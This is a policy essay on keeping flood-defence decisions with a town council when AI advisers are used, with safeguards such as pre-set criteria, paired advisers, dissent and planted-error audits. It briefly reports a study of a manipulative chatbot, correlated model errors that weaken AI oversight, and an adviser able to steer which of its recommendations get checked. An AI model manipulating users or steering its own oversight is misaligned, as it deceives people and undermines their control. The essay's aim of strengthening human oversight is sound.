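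An experiment suggests that people may feel they have lost control even when AI brings good results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, and others read about AI that brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The AI version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points.

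Three other groups each read about the same benefits and one risk. The feeling of lost control averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials. It averaged 5.43 among those who read that the government could become dependent on AI, 5.43 among those who read that nobody could easily see how the AI reached its decisions, and 5.36 among those who read that people might be unable to challenge those decisions. In all three groups, trust in government was lower than among people who read about human officials, and between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

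Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a pattern in which AI first gains support because it is efficient, and its wider use then makes the loss of control more obvious. Their experiment can't show that this will happen over time. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AI, because no group read about the corresponding faults of human officials, who can be just as hard to understand or challenge.

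These attitudes can change. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had an algorithm or a human manager assign tasks to more than 1,500 American workers, then asked about AI in public policy. Working for an algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance but not their political views, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Expert comments did change those views. Positive ones raised support for AI in government and negative ones lowered it, even among people who had started with the opposite opinion.

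Residents can vote council members out, but they can't remove an AI system unless the council keeps the power to replace it. This is a more lasting reason to leave the decision with people than current public opinion, which a good information campaign could change. Even someone who cares only about results should take public opposition into account, because a relocation plan is likely to go badly if the families refuse to cooperate.

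### Who takes the blame

People often argue that humans should keep the decision because somebody has to answer for mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

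One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The valve was stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them.

The idea also helps explain what happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and it had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system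 was in control.

Council members have more control than Vasquez had. They can choose whether to buy an adviser, demand tests and refuse a recommendation, so it is fair to hold them responsible for relying on a system that nobody had examined. The finance officer who signs the adviser's report is more likely to become a moral crumple zone, particularly if managers allow only an hour for the check. If the wall fails, the officer will be easy to identify from the signature, and the supplier may point out that the town was responsible for the review.

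Elish's argument therefore supports keeping the decision with people only if they can influence it. The council would still be responsible if it handed the decision to the AI system, because voters could blame it for doing so. If the council said openly that the system was deciding, that might even be more honest than a vote in which members had no real say.

### Many small delegations

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that delegating decisions to AI could leave people with too little influence overall, even if each delegation makes sense by itself. Governments and companies serve people, they argue, partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

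When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it faster in another. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits lobbying for rules that favour automation, and a state that collects most of its tax from such companies has less reason to listen to everyone else. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and nobody wants the result. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent.

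In the flood town, the council might first let the adviser make the forecasts, then devise the options, then approve small contracts. Each step saves money, and the council doesn't replace its engineers as they retire. Ten years later the members still vote under the same rules, but nobody in town can design an alternative, so they would accept a more expensive proposal than before.

One objection is that people can have political power without being economically necessary. Pensioners no longer work, yet governments are often reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on a state that other people still staff and pay for. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exports were associated with less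 democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect.

People with trustworthy AI advisers might also notice the problem and vote to reverse it. Whether they could would depend partly on competition, because Kulveit and colleagues expect any country or company that holds back alone to lose out. Their argument is largely conceptual and doesn't specify how much delegation is too much, so a council can't use it to decide whether to let an adviser rank its flood projects. But it does give the council a reason to consider, before delegating a task, the cost of taking it back, which an estimate of one year's savings would leave out.

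## Arrangements meant to keep the decision with the council

A council that keeps its vote can still lose effective authority before it meets, because someone else may have chosen the discount rate, left out an option or made a mistake that no member will catch. Councils can guard against this at every stage of a decision. But researchers have tested most of the safeguards, if at all, on people doing short online tasks, so there is little evidence about how well they work in real councils.

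### Setting the criteria before seeing the options

In the flood example, relocation ranks first at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent and the wetland ranks first at 6 per cent. A member who already wants the wetland can therefore argue for 6 per cent and present it as a technical judgement. To prevent this, the council votes on the discount rate, which effects to count and any extra weight for poorer households before the adviser estimates any option. Members can change these choices later, but only by a public vote, and the report must then show the results under both the old and new criteria.

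The best evidence comes from a hiring study, *Constructed Criteria* (2005), in which Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. Participants tended to decide that whatever qualification the man had was the important one. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning who the applicants were, the bias disappeared.

European procurement law has a similar rule. In the Lianakis case (C-532/06, 2008), a Greek town invited bids for a land survey, and its evaluation committee set the weights for the criteria only after the bids had arrived. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the committee could not do this.

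Voting on criteria takes a meeting and some help from a finance officer. It works less well when members can guess which projects are coming, because anyone who knows that a high discount rate favours cheap projects can vote for a high rate in advance. Members also need to be able to amend the list of criteria, because it may omit something important.

### A first judgment before the advice

People who see an AI system's view first tend to stay close to it. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary influenced them more when it came before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Before members open the adviser's report, a council can therefore ask them to write down which option they favour, why, and what would change their minds. The town can also compare these notes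 with the votes to measure how far members move towards the adviser's view.

This is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI system suggested answers, which were wrong for about a quarter of the meals. Participants either made a first choice before seeing its suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Others got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

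| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people reject wrong advice, though they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It did not significantly improve performance overall. Going by the averages, correct answers fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, although that difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would do more harm than good with an adviser that is wrong only 1 time in 20, unless its errors are very serious. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that writing down a first judgment works better than the other two.

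Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-made plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference from people given no prompt was not significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt.

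In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot tried to manipulate 150 people while they planned a trip and a presentation. A simple, well-timed warning cut the share of its suggestions that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Requiring people to write a reply to the warning had no detectable extra benefit. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can tire of constant alerts. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* had more success with a different method, showing people only part of the AI's explanation.

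In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, the economist Jason Collins doubts that researchers repeat enough of these experiments to show which effects are real, and suspects that many cost too much to replicate. Writing down a first judgment takes a member only half an hour, so a town can try it without strong evidence that it works. The notes should stay private until after the vote, since a member who has announced a preference may defend it against good advice.

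### What the adviser's report has to include

Requiring a range of options protects the council from a take-it-or-leave-it vote. The report might have to include doing nothing, the cheapest workable project, one option from the town's engineers and one from residents. It should also give the number of designs the adviser scored and the reasons for dropping the closest alternatives. American environmental law already requires federal agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives to major projects, including taking no action.

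Whoever writes the list can satisfy a rule requiring several options by including ones that nobody would choose. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger described officials offering a choice between nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. Giving council members the right to add and amend options would partly solve this problem, provided the town assesses their options as carefully as the others and by a fixed date. That takes staff time, and members could use the right to delay a vote, so the council might limit each member to one addition.

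The report should also show whether the ranking depends on a value judgement or an uncertain forecast. This table gives the project with the highest net present value under different discount rates and amounts of flood damage:

| Discount rate | Damage as forecast | Damage 10% lower | Damage 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Relocation | Relocation | Wetland |
| 3.5% | Relocation | Wetland, by 0.1 million | Wetland |
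| 4.5% | Wall | Wetland | Wetland |
| 6% | Wetland | Wetland | Wetland |

Members who see only the result for a 3.5 per cent discount rate and the original forecast would think relocation was the best project. The table shows that they need to be fairly confident in the damage forecast to choose it. Counting the cells that favour each project would be a mistake, because the cells are not equally likely and someone who wanted the wetland could add more rows with high discount rates. The council should therefore choose the range of values to test when it sets its criteria.

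### Two advisers with different sources of error

A second adviser can expose a mistake only if it is unlikely to make the same one. Two copies of a model are trained on the same texts, so if those texts omit a flood in 1890, both copies will leave it out. Their answers may still differ because language models choose words partly at random, but averaging many runs removes only that random variation.

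Models from different companies also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of two equally good advisers would cut the typical error by 23 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, but by only 6 per cent at 0.77.

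Part of that correlation comes from the events, not the models. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors match on every toss, although neither is biased. Spiro's figure therefore probably overstates how far the models share mistakes.

Questions with known answers give a clearer picture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that three leading models from different companies, which judged other models' answers correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, had an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two advisers each get a share p of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

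p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are wrong in 1.2 per cent of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, that figure rises to 6.6 per cent, so agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Studies disagree on whether choosing a different company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found little difference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

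A town will probably gain more by using advisers with different information and methods. It could pair a language model with a conventional river model from the national flood agency, have a different official write the instructions for each, and keep each adviser's output from the other. A third person would then compare the advisers' assumptions, since two reports can recommend the same wall for incompatible reasons.

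The town also needs a record of where AI was used, because an engineer's "independent" estimate may come from the same chatbot. The British Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) include a similar suggestion that the armed forces track how different AI systems inform many smaller actions and how people have checked them. The main drawbacks of a second adviser are the extra fee and the work of settling disagreements.

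### Written reasons for accepting advice

Officials often have to explain why they rejected advice but not why they followed it. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that councillors who had approved a development against their officers' advice should have given proper reasons. Councillors who follow such advice can usually rely on the officers' report for their reasons. If the same practice applied to an AI adviser, agreeing with it would be the easiest choice.

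The town could instead require members to give short reasons for every vote. A member who accepts the wall would name the assumption that choice most depends on and cite one piece of evidence for it from outside the report. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that.

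Council members usually know what their voters want, so the reasons they give may be written to please those voters. Members could also have a chatbot write their reasons. Requiring them to cite an outside source makes both harder, but a rushed member can still copy a citation from a colleague.

### A dissenter who disagrees

An appointed dissenter is supposed to stop a group from settling on the adviser's recommendation before anyone has argued against it. Traditionally this is a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three forms of devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. The real dissenter led the group to more and better solutions. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

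Charlan Nemeth argues in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that people think harder when they face someone who sincerely disagrees with them. The first judgments make such a person easy to find. If the adviser recommends the wall, the chair can ask a member who originally preferred the wetland to speak first, and give that member ten hours of an engineer's time. If everyone wants the wall, the council can invite a critic from the next village.

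Dissent takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups doing a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer.

An AI system can also play devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using recommendations from a separate AI model. A chatbot that argued against the model's recommendation and answered the group's replies helped people judge when to rely on the model, while one that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect. The benefit appeared mainly in cases like those in the model's training data, not in unfamiliar ones, where the model was right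 only 48 per cent of the time. Groups with the chatbot that helped performed best but rated their own performance lowest, so members might vote to stop using it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that didn't know the right answer. In 138 groups of three, each member had some information about job candidates that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. The chatbot summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with the chatbot and 32.6 per cent of those without one. The experiment can't separate the effect of challenging early agreement from that of the summaries and encouragement. Information is scattered among council members too, for example when only one of them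 knows about a blocked drain.

An AI devil's advocate may help junior members feel less alone in disagreeing. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said of the AI, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

### Active approval

If silence counts as consent, a tied vote or a cancelled meeting lets the adviser's plan go ahead. Lawmakers sometimes choose such a rule to make a decision harder to block. Since 2011, certain fines on eurozone countries that break the EU's budget rules have taken effect unless a large majority of finance ministers votes against them within ten days. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations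 on average, though most of those studies concerned individuals, not councils.

Under active approval, a plan lapses if the council hasn't voted for it by the deadline. Waiting for a vote causes delay, which matters most in an emergency. Approval can also become a formality. Many American councils approve dozens of routine items, listed on a consent calendar, in a single vote, and an AI-proposed plan could be among them. Letting any member remove an item for separate debate reduces that risk if at least one member reads the list before the vote.

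### Building in stages and scoring the forecasts

Staged commitments limit the damage from forecasts that nobody can check in advance. Relocating 200 families would cost 60 million, or 300,000 each. The town could first move the 50 families most willing to leave, for 15 million. If costs ran 40 per cent over, it would overspend by 6 million and could stop there, instead of overspending by 24 million on the whole project.

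The council should decide beforehand what would make it stop, such as a cost above 350,000 per family. Otherwise members may continue because of what they have already spent. Working in stages can also raise the total cost, since the town would have to maintain roads and sewers for a half-empty street. A demolished house can't be put back, so working in stages does more to limit the size of a mistake than to make it reversible.

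A government can do this over a longer period, as with London's tidal defences. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan sets dates for future decisions, including one by 2040 on what should follow the Thames Barrier. The agency updates the plan as evidence on sea levels comes in.

Scoring the adviser requires forecasts that the town can check within a year or two. The adviser might have to give the probability that the lowest building bid will be under 40 million, or that at least 50 families will accept an offer. A common measure is the Brier score:

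(forecast probability − result)²

Each forecast is scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser that gives a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The town should compare the adviser's average with that of its engineers on the same questions. Good short-term scores are only weak evidence that the adviser can predict flood damage in 30 years.

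### Planted errors and trials of human oversight

Planting errors in reports can show whether a council is careful or hasty, which override rates can't. An auditor who doesn't work for the adviser's supplier takes an old report, inserts a material error, such as a flood risk of 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 20, and gives it to the reviewers as an exercise. Airports use a similar method, with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and records whether the screeners notice.

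If planted errors are frequent, reviewers will look harder than they normally do. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. The town should therefore mix a few faulty reports with many sound ones, although this makes the test slow. If reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted errors, the true rate at which they catch similar errors could be anywhere between 26 and 88 per cent. The auditor also has to keep the faulty reports out of real votes.

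The economist Johannes Walter wants governments to test human oversight before they rely on it. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that the EU's AI Act require a test for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test compares the results the system would have produced alone with the results when people can intervene. In *The Parliament Magazine*, Walter called for randomised controlled trials, which the final act doesn't require.

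A trial for councils could give some groups the adviser's report alone and others the report plus the safeguards, with a planted error in each report. Showing reliably that the safeguards raised the detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent would take about 95 groups in each half of the trial. A town that votes on five large projects a year would need 38 years to run the trial alone, so it would have to be shared among many councils and use old projects. The trial could measure whether groups caught errors, but not whether they had the right values.

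Walter gives different answers about what should happen if oversight fails. The policy brief says the law should then limit or prohibit human oversight. The magazine article says that if people can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. For a council, the second answer is much easier to defend, because members who can't catch errors in a ranking can stop asking for rankings and still vote.

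Walter also recommends giving people feedback on past decisions. In an experiment he ran with Jan Biermann and John Horton, feedback improved people's decisions and their ability to spot a biased algorithm. An explanation of the algorithm helped them spot the bias but did not improve their decisions. Council members get feedback on their decisions slowly, which is another reason to score short-term forecasts.

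### The two open agency designs

AI safety researchers have proposed similar divisions of work for systems far more capable than a flood adviser. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler suggested organising advanced AI more like an institution, and argued against picturing it as a single agent that forms a plan and carries it out. In his model, some AI systems generate competing proposals, others criticise and compare them, people choose, and further systems carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. Because the plans pass between separate systems, people can inspect them, and no single system controls the whole process.

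David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes a more mathematical arrangement. People and AI systems first build a formal model of the relevant part of the world. People then specify which outcomes they want and which they forbid. AI systems search for a plan and must supply a proof that, within the model, the plan respects those limits. A much simpler program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the system that found the plan.

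Drexler's model is still a way of thinking about design. Many current products divide work among several AI agents, but those agents often all run on the same model. Dalrymple's ideas led to Safeguarded AI, a research programme for which the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million. The programme has not produced a system that could verify a town's flood plan.

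Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), questioned an earlier version of Drexler's ideas, partly because a single general agent might outperform a collection of specialised services. The evidence on correlated errors raises another problem, since separating the proposer from the critic does little good if both make the same mistakes. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model and not to the world. A proof that the flood wall is safe would not cover the next village if the model left that village out.

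A town can use the same division of roles without the advanced technology. One system or team proposes options, another with different data assesses them, and the council chooses. Under either design, people still have to judge whether the model is good enough.

### One full procedure in the flood town

Suppose the town's council has seven members. In the first week they agree on a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, count families' attachment to their homes as a loss of 4 million under relocation, and ask for results at other rates. They then write down their first judgments. Four favour the wall, two the wetland and one relocation.

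Two advisers estimate all the options. One member asks for a lower wall with a smaller wetland, which never ranks first. The advisers disagree about the rest:

| Project | Net present value, first adviser (millions) | Net present value, second adviser (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 24.4 | 13.6 |
| Relocation | 23.3 | 8.8 |
| Wetland | 22.4 | 16.2 |

An engineer traces the difference to one assumption, the yearly chance of a serious flood, which the first adviser put at 1 in 20 and the second at 1 in 24. The river records are too short to show which estimate is right. A member who preferred the wetland from the start opens the debate. The council votes five to two to build the wetland, reserve the land for a wall and review the flood records in five years. Each member gives written reasons.

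The hours below are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Step | Hours per member | Hours for staff and outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | 2 | 10 |
| Write first judgments | 0.5 | 1 |
| Collect options and run both advisers | 0 | 60 |
| Compare and check the assumptions | 0 | 40 |
| Read the report and ask questions | 4 | 12 |
| Hear the dissenter and debate | 2 | 10 |
| Vote and write reasons | 1 | 3 |
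| Review results over two years | 1.5 | 14 |
| Total | 11 | 150 |

Seven members and their staff would spend 227 hours in total. At £60 an hour, that is about £14,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of the wetland. Planted-error exercises and the advisers' fees would be extra. For a £50,000 drain repair, the same procedure would cost more than a quarter of the budget, so the town should reserve it for large or irreversible projects.

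### The trade-off with speed

Delay costs the flood town far more than the hours spent on the procedure. If the procedure adds eight weeks, the expected flood damage during that time is about half a million. The procedure is worth that loss if it improves the town's chance of avoiding a 5 million mistake by a little over 10 percentage points, but nobody has measured whether it would. The town can shorten the delay by setting its criteria and writing down its first judgments while the advisers are still working.

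A national cabinet has less time for this. The United Arab Emirates, for example, lists fast decision-making as a main aim. A cabinet with 30 items a week could not spend 11 hours per minister on each, because each minister would need 330 hours and a week has only 168.

Time pressure can also make the AI's advice harder to resist. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their first assessment towards the AI's, and the results suggest that they stayed closer to the AI's figure when pressed for time. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment found no clear effect of a deadline on whether people followed wrong advice, so the risk may depend on the task.

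A cabinet could use the full procedure for a few decisions a year and a short one for the rest, with a time limit on any emergency powers. If the AI adviser sorts the decisions between the two, it controls which of its own recommendations get a proper check. Ministers could instead set the threshold for the full procedure in advance, based on a decision's cost and how hard it would be to reverse. They could also send a random 1 in 20 of the routine decisions through the full procedure, so that neither the staff nor the adviser's developers could predict which ones people would examine.
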